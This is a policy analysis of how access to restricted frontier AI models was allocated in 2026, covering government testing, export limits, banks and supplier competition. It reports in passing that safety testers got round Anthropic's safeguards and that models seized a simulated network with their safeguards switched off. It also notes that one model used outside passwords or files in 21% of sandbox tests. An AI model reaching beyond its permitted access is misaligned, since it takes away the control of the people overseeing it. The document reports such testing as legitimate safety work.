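Congress's existing check on designations did little in this case. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to notify congressional committees and explain the basis for excluding a supplier. Hegseth sent his letters to the committees when he made the designation, and they did not describe what milder measures the Pentagon had considered. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which could give legislators more information about how the models behave in use.

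The Pentagon's inspector general can examine classified records and could investigate both the designation and the military's use of AI. The defence secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, but Congress must then be notified. An inspector general reviews whether officials followed the rules, and can do little if the rules themselves permit too much.

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from the litigation. Anthropic's lawsuits made public the memo and the private emails, which officials might otherwise have kept secret for years. Their disclosure depended on a supplier willing to refuse the clause openly and able to afford a lawsuit.

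Outsiders have even less control over the supplier's decision. Freedom of information law does not apply to Anthropic, and no inspector general reviews its usage policy. Its shareholders can pressure it, but they may care more about lost government revenue than about surveillance. Anthropic could give up either limit in its next contract, and if that contract covered classified work, the public might not find out.

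## Access for other countries

The Pentagon can punish an American supplier that refuses its terms, but other governments have no comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI, although their banks and utilities face the same attackers. In 2026 Britain tested models early under agreements with developers, while European banks had to ask for access. Most countries, including India and Kenya, depended largely on general release, and Anthropic refused China access outright.

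### Britain's testing agreements

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to study what advanced models can do and how well their safeguards work. By May 2026 it had about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Developers voluntarily let it test models before release.

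Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access that the company's agreements gave the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both received models at several stages of development, in versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also saw internal documents about the safeguards and the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave to requests, whereas an ordinary customer sees only whether the model answers.

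The testers found several ways round the safeguards, including some that worked on many kinds of harmful request. Anthropic patched some weaknesses, and one discovery led it to redesign the whole structure of its safeguards. This is Anthropic's own account, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate how often outsiders get past its safeguards.

Early access also helps the British government warn others. The institute tested Mythos Preview in April and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Eight days after Anthropic announced the model, two ministers told company leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*).

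The institute's latest results came out on 1 December. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

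The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI can break into any well-run company, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said. But the centre still used the result to advise British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and it had that evidence only because the institute could test the models.

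### The interruption in September

The UK institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".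 As described, the policy delays the institute's access but does not permanently ban it, so the institute's early work on Astra is consistent with the policy if American testers went first.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the newspaper's claim that lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, had brought this about.

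The evidence for each part of the story differs:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The institute lacked Mythos 5.1 at launch | Confirmed by its director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| US officials asked developers to hold back new models | Politico's report, which a British official confirmed to Bloomberg |
| The request was the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | Unconfirmed; Anthropic declined to comment |
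| The administration reversed the request | The Telegraph's report; Trump's spokespeople and both developers did not immediately respond to Reuters |
| The institute tested Anthropic's models again | Reported at the launch of Mythos 5.2 in November |

De Zoete wrote in the letter that Anthropic had said at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Britain was therefore not singled out. The institute's work on version 5.2, reported by Help Net Security, shows that access had returned in practice, whatever the White House formally decided, but not whether American officials still insist on testing first.

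The institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1, although outside testers had good reason to examine it. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, the model used outside passwords or files in 21% of scenarios, far more often than version 5.2. RUSI argues that outside evaluators need more access as models become more sophisticated. British testers' access instead became less certain, because an informal American request was apparently enough to interrupt a voluntary agreement.

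### European banks without Mythos

Large American banks began testing Mythos Preview in April, while most of their European competitors had no access to it. The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, arranged a call with their chief risk officers to discuss the threat from the model. Investor.bg's *ЕЦБ проучва AI модела Mythos на Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reported that some European bankers and officials hoped to learn about the model informally at that week's World Bank and International Monetary Fund meetings.

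European officials differed on how widely access should be granted. ECB president Christine Lagarde praised Anthropic for limiting the release while it considered safeguards. A week later Joachim Nagel, head of Germany's central bank, called for all institutions to have access, to keep competition fair and prevent misuse. His point about competition is sound, since German banks compete with JPMorganChase for customers. His point about misuse is weaker, because each additional institution with access gives intruders another set of accounts to steal.

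Anthropic planned to admit some British banks first. On 21 April, unnamed sources said that banks elsewhere in Europe would follow within days or weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say*. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing abroad in June, but without a full list of members, outsiders cannot check how many European banks joined or when.

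In late May the ECB told banks to fix their technology faster because AI was shortening the time available (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). US regulators had set no formal expectations. A European bank without access to Mythos could therefore face stricter demands from its supervisor than an American bank that had access.

When Commerce lifted its ban on foreign nationals on 30 June, Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*. A European member of Glasswing therefore still lacked access after the ban ended.

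The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Claude Mythos 5 in September. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the agency was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra after five months of talks with Anthropic. About ten days earlier, Anthropic had given American organisations a newer version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA's tests can inform European banks but do not give them access to the model.

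Mistral AI, a French developer, responded to the banks' exclusion by starting work on its own model. The US Commerce Department would find it harder to cut off a French supplier by letter. But the banks would still need Mistral's permission to use a hosted model, and Mistral would have to decide how to keep a strong hacking tool away from criminals. Because the project only started in spring, it also did little for banks that wanted to find their security flaws that summer.

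### India and Kenya

Countries with neither a leading developer nor a testing agreement had fewer ways to get early access. India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met banks and officials on 23 April to discuss possible threats from Mythos. Such a meeting can prompt banks to install updates faster or prepare for an attack, but they cannot learn from it which unknown flaws are in their own software.

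India's size would still have helped some of its organisations. An Indian payment system used by a tenth of the population would exceed the 100 million people at risk that Anthropic cited for most Glasswing partners. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even a system used by every Kenyan would fall short. Selecting by the number of people at risk therefore favours large countries and suppliers with customers around the world.

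Suppose a Kenyan bank wanted to search its own payment software in 2026. Unless Anthropic chose it for Glasswing, it could get the following:

| From | What the bank could use |
|---|---|
| April | Weaker public models, such as Claude Opus |
| 9 June | Fable 5, for three days until the suspension |
| 1 July | Fable 5 again, with its cyber safeguards |
| 6 October | A Mythos model, if Anthropic approved it for Defense Access |

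The bank would have waited six months longer than the first partners for a chance to use Mythos directly. An Indian bank outside Glasswing would have been in the same position. Large customers on a Claude Enterprise plan could get scan results from Mythos in August, but a small bank may not have such a contract.

Price would probably not have been the main obstacle. If the bank's software has 5 million lines of about ten tokens each, a model has to read 50 million tokens to go through it once. That costs $400 at the current price of Mythos 5.2 and would have cost $1,250 at Glasswing's original price. Longer analysis would cost more, but paying specialists to check the findings and repair the software could easily cost more than the analysis itself.

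A national cyber agency might find it harder than a bank to qualify for restricted models, because Anthropic is cautious about military, intelligence and police customers. In many countries, the people who defend government networks work for one of those services. The agency can use public models, but it may have to hire an approved foreign company for work that requires restricted ones.

Open-weight models are another option. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight model would have appeared between August and November. The Kenyan bank could then have used it without asking Anthropic, but attackers could also have used it against the bank.

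Mythos Preview may have a longer lead over downloadable models than earlier models had. In February the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that trend. A longer lead would give defenders more time before attackers could download an equivalent model, provided they had access to Mythos Preview.

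### China

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but a Chinese company could still buy Claude through a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region Anthropic does not serve, wherever the customer operates.

Anthropic's reason was that authoritarian governments can legally force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A parent company could pass that pressure on to a subsidiary in Singapore or London. Anthropic also feared that such companies would use Claude to develop military applications or train competing models through distillation.

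The ownership rule is easier to enforce than the June directive's nationality rule because Anthropic can examine a company's shareholders before signing a contract. The two rules also exclude different people. The directive would have barred both a Chinese engineer at a French bank and a French engineer at a Chinese-owned company in Paris, while the ownership rule allows the Chinese engineer to use Claude and bars only the French one.

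The ownership rule applies to some harmless businesses, such as a Swedish manufacturer that uses Claude to write manuals and has a Chinese majority owner. It can also miss dangerous ones, such as a hostile agency's front company with local shareholders.

At a conference in Singapore in April 2026, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. US officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved and directed the request. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied any link to the government.

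Anthropic had good grounds to refuse access, whoever was right. It could not have checked how a think tank close to the Chinese state used Mythos Preview, and the model was good enough at hacking that Anthropic was also withholding it from nearly all Americans.

### Favouring allies and excluding rivals

The security argument is stronger for excluding China than for making Britain wait. A rival's intelligence service could use Mythos to attack the countries that supplied it, and no contract would prevent that. Even a few months of exclusion would be useful because it gives defenders time to repair their systems.

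American officials could argue that a short delay for allies serves the same purpose. If a new model can find flaws in US government networks, it makes sense to fix them before more people have the model, since even a friendly government can suffer a leak. But the British institute had years of experience with unreleased models, and its findings had strengthened Anthropic's safeguards for American users too. A delay of a few days might do little harm, but if the institute gets access only after release, its findings will come too late to fix problems before then.

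The White House also has a political reason to control access. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration now judges partners by how much they help the United States win the AI race, and treats models, chips and data centres as sources of influence. Controlling access can be useful in bargaining, but it is hard to defend as a safety measure if a country's political usefulness matters more than how securely it would handle the model.

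National restrictions are also a poor fit for software used in many countries. An Indian company that sells banking software abroad could use Mythos to protect its customers everywhere. If it lacks access, any American bank that uses its software stays exposed too.

Excluding companies from rival countries can also harm people in third countries. If a Kenyan payment service runs on software from a Chinese-owned supplier, Anthropic's rule prevents that supplier from using Claude to find flaws in the software. The Kenyan service could apply for access itself, but it may not have the supplier's source code or the right to change it. This harm doesn't justify giving Mythos to the supplier, because the Chinese government could demand access through it.

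The June directive showed that an ally that depends on American permission can lose access to a model. According to The Next Web, British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable 5 into their work lost it without warning. Few of them can have depended on it heavily, because the model was only three days old, but the directive would have applied equally to one they had used for years.

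Britain asked for an exemption from the ban, but the US government refused. The ban also covered cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted. The European Commission warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners, but neither Britain nor the EU could appeal the decision.

A country that fears another cut-off has a reason to prefer models it controls. Downloaded weights keep working whatever the US government decides, and some of the strongest open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese. By restricting its allies' access, the United States could push some of them towards its main rival's technology. Those models carry their own security risks. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports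 that in October American and European regulators were questioning banks about their use of Chinese-built models. The questions suggest that regulators take the possibility of such a shift seriously, but they don't show that the June ban caused any bank to switch.

### What governments changed

Britain provides the clearest evidence of a government response. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. The assessment is a first step towards a new policy, but it does not change what hospitals or ministries buy.

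British ministers also used the ban to argue for more domestic AI. In June, Narayan complained that the whole country had just lost access to the world's leading AI, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall had already called for greater British control over AI in April, before the ban (DSIT, 2026). She also promised to work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

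Four days after the directive, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The government can hardly have designed that programme in four days, so the spending is not evidence that the ban changed British policy.

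The money, roughly $2 billion, would not make Britain independent of American developers. It is about 3% of what Anthropic alone is expected to spend on computing over the following year. It could fund specialised models and security research, which might give Britain something to bargain with, but it could not fund a general model to replace Claude or GPT.

The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) called for a rethink of how critical infrastructure uses overseas models, now that the US government has shown it can withdraw them. It also warned that sovereign control of AI is a complex problem. A British power company could prepare for a withdrawal more cheaply than through sovereign control by keeping a second model ready and making sure its staff can work without either. But a backup from another American developer would not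 help much if the US government restricted both.

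## When the supplier competes with its customers

Keeping a second AI model ready protects a company against a developer's commercial decisions as well as a government's orders. Companies that build products on someone else's model need this protection most, because the developer often sells a similar product. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, a widely used AI programming tool, two weeks after a competitor had bought it.

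### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose which AI models to use to write, explain and correct software. Many of those models come from other companies, including OpenAI, which had supplied Cursor for nearly four years. OpenAI also sells its own coding agent, Codex.

SpaceX absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February and agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) described the goal as a coding agent that could compete with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and similar products from Microsoft and Google. The purchase closed on 14 August. By then Cursor offered Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI was therefore supplying a company that sold both a rival coding tool and a rival model.

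OpenAI gave notice on 28 August and proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) said the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, a practice Musk called an industry standard. A coding tool would be a good place to do this again, because it sends the model a steady flow of real programming problems and receives the answers.

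The contract let OpenAI cancel only during a limited period after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI did not say how long the period was, but it was probably 90 days, because the proposed date was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. This deadline helps explain why OpenAI acted before SpaceX had much time to break any terms. Cursor could keep the models it already had until November but would get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched six days later.

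Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* (International Business Times) also quoted his estimate that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers who wanted those models could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or go through Azure or Bedrock. But *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that several of Cursor's features depended on access that Cursor itself arranged, so a personal account would not have replaced everything.

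OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that covers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that SpaceX had by then renamed the product Grok Build. The main practical effect of the dispute was that Cursor's customers went 90 days without built-in access to Astra, if OpenAI kept to its August statement about new models.

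### Was it trust or competition?

IDC judged in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument" and strengthened Codex. The timing supports this, because OpenAI had supplied Cursor for years and objected only after a rival bought it. But the timing also fits OpenAI's explanation, because the new owner was the company it distrusted.

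The reversal is more informative, because a wish to weaken a competitor does not explain it. SpaceX competed with OpenAI at least as much in December as it had in August. In the meantime, OpenAI had obtained stronger protections over how SpaceX may use the models and their answers, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). A supplier worried about copying would ask for such protections.

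However, neither company disclosed the financial terms, so OpenAI may also have obtained a better price. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestions that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI, but nothing confirms either. The cancellation notice would have given OpenAI bargaining power in any of these cases.

Other developers can also have mixed motives. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised Cursor more computing capacity for Claude, even though Claude Code competes with Cursor. Anthropic had a chance to win OpenAI's share of Cursor's business, and it was a large customer of SpaceX's data centres.

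SpaceX now has a similar conflict of interest. It owns a product in which programmers choose between its own Grok models and those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and it could steer them towards Grok. The promise that Grok Build will keep supporting other companies' models does not cover which model it recommends or selects by default.

### Anthropic, Windsurf and OpenAI

In June 2025, Anthropic limited the coding tool Windsurf's use of Claude amid reports that OpenAI was considering buying Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude after discovering that OpenAI employees had used the model for internal benchmarking before a major launch.

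AI Central attributes both decisions to a term in Anthropic's contracts that forbids customers from using its models to build competing AI systems. That term explains the second decision better than the first, because a report about a possible takeover is not a breach and the newsletter does not describe any breach by Windsurf. Anthropic may have feared that OpenAI would learn from Claude's answers through Windsurf, or it may not have wanted to improve a product that OpenAI was about to own.

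In both the Windsurf and Cursor cases, a developer limited a tool's access to its models because of who owned the tool or might soon own it. OpenAI had the stronger justification in the Cursor case. It waited until the purchase was complete, whereas Windsurf had only a potential owner when its access was limited. OpenAI also cited past breaches by the buyer's companies and gave 76 days' notice.

This kind of restriction can harm a start-up even if the company is never sold. If its tool would lose one of its best models under a new owner, potential buyers will offer less for the company, and customers may hesitate to depend on the tool. The founders therefore have a reason not to rely on one supplier, or not to sell the company to that supplier's rivals.

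Cursor was in a strong position because it had Claude and Grok as alternatives, as well as its own model, Composer 2, which it had built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, Cursor has since told two congressional committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Political pressure could therefore make Cursor give up Kimi, even though no supplier can withdraw an open-weight model.

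### The incentive to serve competitors badly

A developer can weaken a competitor by refusing to supply it, which attracts attention, or by giving it slower or less reliable service. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier uses its control over an input to weaken its downstream competitors. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models mathematically when foreclosure is profitable. The paper appeared in April, four months before the dispute over Cursor.

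In the model, one provider sells inference, which is running a trained AI model to answer requests. Independent companies buy it through an API and build applications on it. The provider also has its own application, and customers choose among all of them. The provider sets the quality of service separately for its own application and for its rivals. Quality covers speed, reliability, how much text a request may contain, and which features are available.

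The table gives the symbols, with values chosen here for illustration. Margin, price and cost are in the model's own units rather than dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How much of an application's quality depends on inference rather than its maker's own work | 0.6 |
| m | The provider's profit margin on its own application | 1 |
| sᵤ | Market share of the provider's application | 0.3 |
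| s | Market share of each rival | 0.1 |
| γ | How steeply the cost of good service rises | 0.2 |
| p | The price a rival pays for API access | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| ρ | The probability that a rival enters the market using this provider | 0.5 |
| η | The percentage change in that probability when service quality rises by 1% | 0.5 |
| qᵤ, qᵢ | Quality of service for the provider's application and for each rival | To be calculated |

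The main result is a formula for the difference in quality:

qᵤ − qᵢ = (1/γ) × { α m sᵤ [(1 − sᵤ) + s] − p ρ η / qᵢ }

The first part inside the curly brackets is the business the provider gains by favouring its own application. Some customers come because that application gets better, and others because rivals' applications get worse. The second part is the API revenue the provider loses when worse service drives rivals away. Discrimination is profitable only if the gain exceeds the loss.

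The provider therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own application earns a high margin, and less when the API price is high, because each rival is then more valuable as a customer. Rivals that can easily leave are also safer, because η is higher. Besides slowing a rival's answers, discrimination can reduce its investment, because a company earns less from improving the rest of its application when the inference is poor.

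### Working through the example

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose market shares and the probability of entry stay fixed. The provider chooses the quality of its own service by balancing extra sales against cost. The extra sales are worth 0.6 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126. Dividing by the cost parameter of 0.2 gives a quality of 0.63.

When the provider chooses the quality q to give rivals, it weighs API revenue against cost and lost sales of its own application. At an access price of 0.2, the best q solves 0.2q² + 0.018q = 0.05, which gives about 0.46. The table compares this with the result at twice the price.

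| | Access price 0.2 | Access price 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality for the provider's own application | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Quality for rivals | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Business gained by favouring its own application | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| API revenue lost | 0.109 | 0.151 |
| Quality gap | 0.17 | None |

At the higher price, the formula gives a slightly negative gap, so the provider has no reason to favour itself. The incentive disappears at a price of about 0.36. In this model, a regulator that capped API prices to help small developers could leave them with worse service, because the cap would make them less valuable to the provider as customers.

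At the lower price, about three-quarters of the 0.17 gap in quality exists because the provider earns more from improving its own application than from improving its rivals'. The rest comes from its incentive to harm competitors. If the provider ignored the effect of rivals' quality on its own sales, it would give them a quality of 0.5, and taking that effect into account lowers the figure by about 0.04. An investigator could not conclude from the gap alone that the provider had sabotaged anyone.

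The formula also cannot explain a complete refusal. With the values above, rivals respond so strongly to the first small improvement in service from zero that offering some service is always more profitable than offering none. OpenAI's plan to end Cursor's contract must therefore have had a cause outside the model, such as the fear of copying, unless the plan counts as poor service rather than refusal. It arguably does, since programmers could still have used their own OpenAI accounts.

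### Keeping back the best model

A developer can also give competitors normal service but withhold its strongest model. Besanson added this possibility in response to Project Glasswing and describes it with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best generally available one, as a fraction of the restricted model's capability. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the best generally available one scores 60, τ is 0.25. The excluded share, κ, is the fraction of paying customers without access to the restricted model.

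If the provider excludes anyone, its gain from foreclosure rises with the gap between tiers. If there is a gap, the gain also rises with the share excluded. Besanson argues that this advantage lasts longer than one from faster service, because a competing provider can match the speed but cannot release someone else's model.

For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ, the excluded share, at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson would want a regulator to look more closely. But 0.95 is too low by the paper's own definition of κ, because Besanson counts about 12 partners among Anthropic's more than 300,000 business customers, which means Anthropic had excluded over 99.9% of them.

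The correction changes the result little, which points to a weakness in the measure. Almost any restricted programme excludes nearly everyone, so κ will nearly always be close to 1. The measure also treats every customer alike, although for competition it matters more which customers are excluded than how many. Excluding a bakery chain from a hacking model gives Anthropic no commercial advantage, but excluding a company that sells security scanners might.

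Anthropic's own security scanner, Claude Security, is a better test of competition between supplier and customers than Glasswing as a whole. It began using Mythos 5 on 21 August, but in early October Anthropic was still not reviewing applications from other companies to build the model into their products. For at least six weeks, a competing company could build the model into its scanner only if Anthropic had picked it as a partner.

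Anthropic had a plausible safety reason for the delay, since it could control what its own product revealed to users but would have had to check other companies' products. The delay could still have helped it win customers. Besanson accepts that a restriction can give the provider an advantage and still benefit society overall if it prevents enough harm. We cannot tell whether it does from the formula for the provider's private gain.

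### How much the numbers can support

Besanson's model has a single provider, whereas a company like Cursor can choose among several. Besanson acknowledges this and adds that software for switching between AI models weakens the incentive to discriminate. Besanson expects the problem to be worst where a product depends on one model's particular features. Cursor's 5% figure suggests it was far from depending on OpenAI in this way.

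The paper also applies the formula to real companies and finds that Google has the strongest incentive to discriminate, followed by OpenAI. It sets many of the values by judgement instead of estimating them from market data, and presents the results as a rough comparison of risk. The paper reports a gap of 0.27 for Google and says that readers can recalculate the gaps from its tables, but the listed values don't produce that figure. With Google's values and the common values, the first part of the formula cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. Subtracting the lost API revenue makes the gap negative, so the formula gives Google no incentive to discriminate.

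The ranking depends heavily on another score, for how many products each company owns and how many people they reach, which is not in the formula. It is reasonable to worry more about Google because it controls a search engine, a browser and a phone system, but that worry does not come from the calculation. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs $35 billion to $95 billion a year is weaker still, because it relies on these gaps and on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user.

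Direct evidence of worse service would be more useful, but it is hard to interpret. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that a capacity shortage or a change in users' requests could produce the same complaints. Besanson also found no public evidence, as of April, that Anthropic favoured Claude Code over other tools built on its API.

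The model's broad logic does not depend on any of these figures. A provider that earns much more from its own application than from supplying its competitors has a reason to favour itself, but customers who can leave give it a reason not to. Microsoft illustrates the second effect. It owns Windows and Office and could have promoted only the models of OpenAI, its long-standing partner, but by March 2026 it had added Claude to its Copilot assistant. Besanson attributes this to competition and regulatory scrutiny.

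### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. This gap is the usual measure of the first Glasswing partners' lead, but it applies only to general work. Companies outside the programme waited longer for the security abilities that made Mythos valuable.

| What an outside company wanted | First date available in 2026 | Days behind the first partners |
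|---|---|---|
| A Mythos-class model for general work | 9 June | 63 |
| Security scans by a Mythos model | 21 August, with a Claude Enterprise plan | 136 |
| Direct use of a Mythos model for security work | 6 October, after verification | 182 |

Because Fable 5 was suspended in June, outsiders also had no steady access for general work until 1 July, 85 days after the announcement. If open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, one could have matched Mythos Preview in security at about the time outsiders got verified access. A competing developer could have ended the lead earlier, since OpenAI was releasing its own security models to vetted customers from April.

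A short lead can have lasting effects if customers sign long contracts. Suppose two security companies each normally win ten three-year contracts a month. For six months, one has a better AI model and wins twelve a month while the other wins eight. When their tools are equal again, the first company has 24 more contracts than the second, and some of these will run for almost three more years.

Repeated head starts could also give some customers a nearly permanent lead. With about eleven weeks between versions of Fable, customers who received each one 63 days early would be ahead of everyone else more than 80% of the time. Anthropic launched Fable for all customers at once, but a smaller group could have such a lead with its restricted models.

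Neither the length of the partners' head start nor Glasswing's published counts of software flaws shows whether the partners gained commercially. Three of the launch partners, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, sell security products, so they had the clearest opportunity to gain. A fair test would compare their sales over time with those of similar companies that Anthropic left out. A simple comparison of partners with non-partners would mislead, because Anthropic picked companies that were already large and successful.

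### Four rules for suppliers that compete

Besanson estimates that an ordinary competition case takes five to ten years, so a ruling on a six-month head start would come long after the lead had ended. The paper instead proposes standing rules for providers that many applications depend on, that sell competing products, and whose customers cannot easily leave. To apply them, a regulator would also need evidence of unequal service or of a large, poorly explained gap between tiers.

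The first of its four rules, equal service quality, would bar a provider from giving its own products materially better service than it gives similar API customers. The provider would publish its response times, error rates and rate limits. Auditors would send identical requests through its app and API at the same time of day and repeat the test for months. The results would never match perfectly, because an app often adds its own instructions or reuses stored answers, so Besanson suggests tolerating a gap of around 0.10 to 0.15 on the model's scale. The gap in the worked example, 0.17, is slightly above that range.

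A routing transparency rule would require a provider whose assistant sends users to other tools to record which tools were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and any commercial relationship that influenced the choice. Besanson did not assess SpaceX, but a similar record for Grok Build could show whether it favours Grok when picking a model for a user. The rule would have less effect on programmers who keep the default setting.

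The requirement for non-discriminatory terms matters most for Cursor and Windsurf. Similar customers would have to get fair and comparable terms, and a provider could not handicap competitors or punish customers for using several suppliers. OpenAI could answer that SpaceX is not similar to other customers, given the record of Musk's companies. That argument is reasonable, since no supplier should have to help a customer copy its product. Anthropic would have more difficulty defending its treatment of Windsurf under the rule, unless it had evidence of a breach or of a specific danger that Windsurf's contract could not prevent.

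The rule would work better if it separated the two concerns. A supplier could demand protections against copying before it serves a competitor's product, as OpenAI eventually did, but would have to keep serving a competitor that accepts and follows them. Auditors would need to see the protections in confidence, because a supplier could otherwise set conditions that no competitor could meet.

Under tier transparency, a provider that restricts its strongest model would have to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and set out the technical conditions for wider release, with regular reviews. Besanson would presume that a restriction meeting these requirements is a genuine safety measure. In April, Besanson judged that Glasswing met them, because Anthropic had explained its purpose, included competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and committed to a broader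 release once it had adequate safeguards.

That judgement was too generous about admission. Anthropic included two large competitors, but it could still have left out a small security company with as good a case for access as CrowdStrike's. To check, a regulator would need to see the refused applications as well as the full list of partners.

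## Proposals for fairer and more accountable allocation

A regulator that could see every refused application would still need a standard for judging them. Proposals for such a standard fall into four groups, which address different failures and could mostly be used together.

| Proposal | Rule | Who would run it | Main cost | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access matched to risk | The more dangerous the model, the fewer and better vetted its users | Safety institutes, or developers with a government | Many people get strong models late or never | Dangerous users get a strong model |
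| Due process | Applicants get published criteria, deadlines, reasons and appeals | The developer, with an outside reviewer | Staff time, and some help to dishonest applicants | Arbitrary refusals |
| Independent allocation | A body with nothing to sell chooses the recipients | A public agency or mixed board | Slower decisions | The developer favours its own customers |
| Reserved access | Developers set aside free or cheap access | Developers, charities and governments | Credits, and people to help use them | Poor or small defenders go without |

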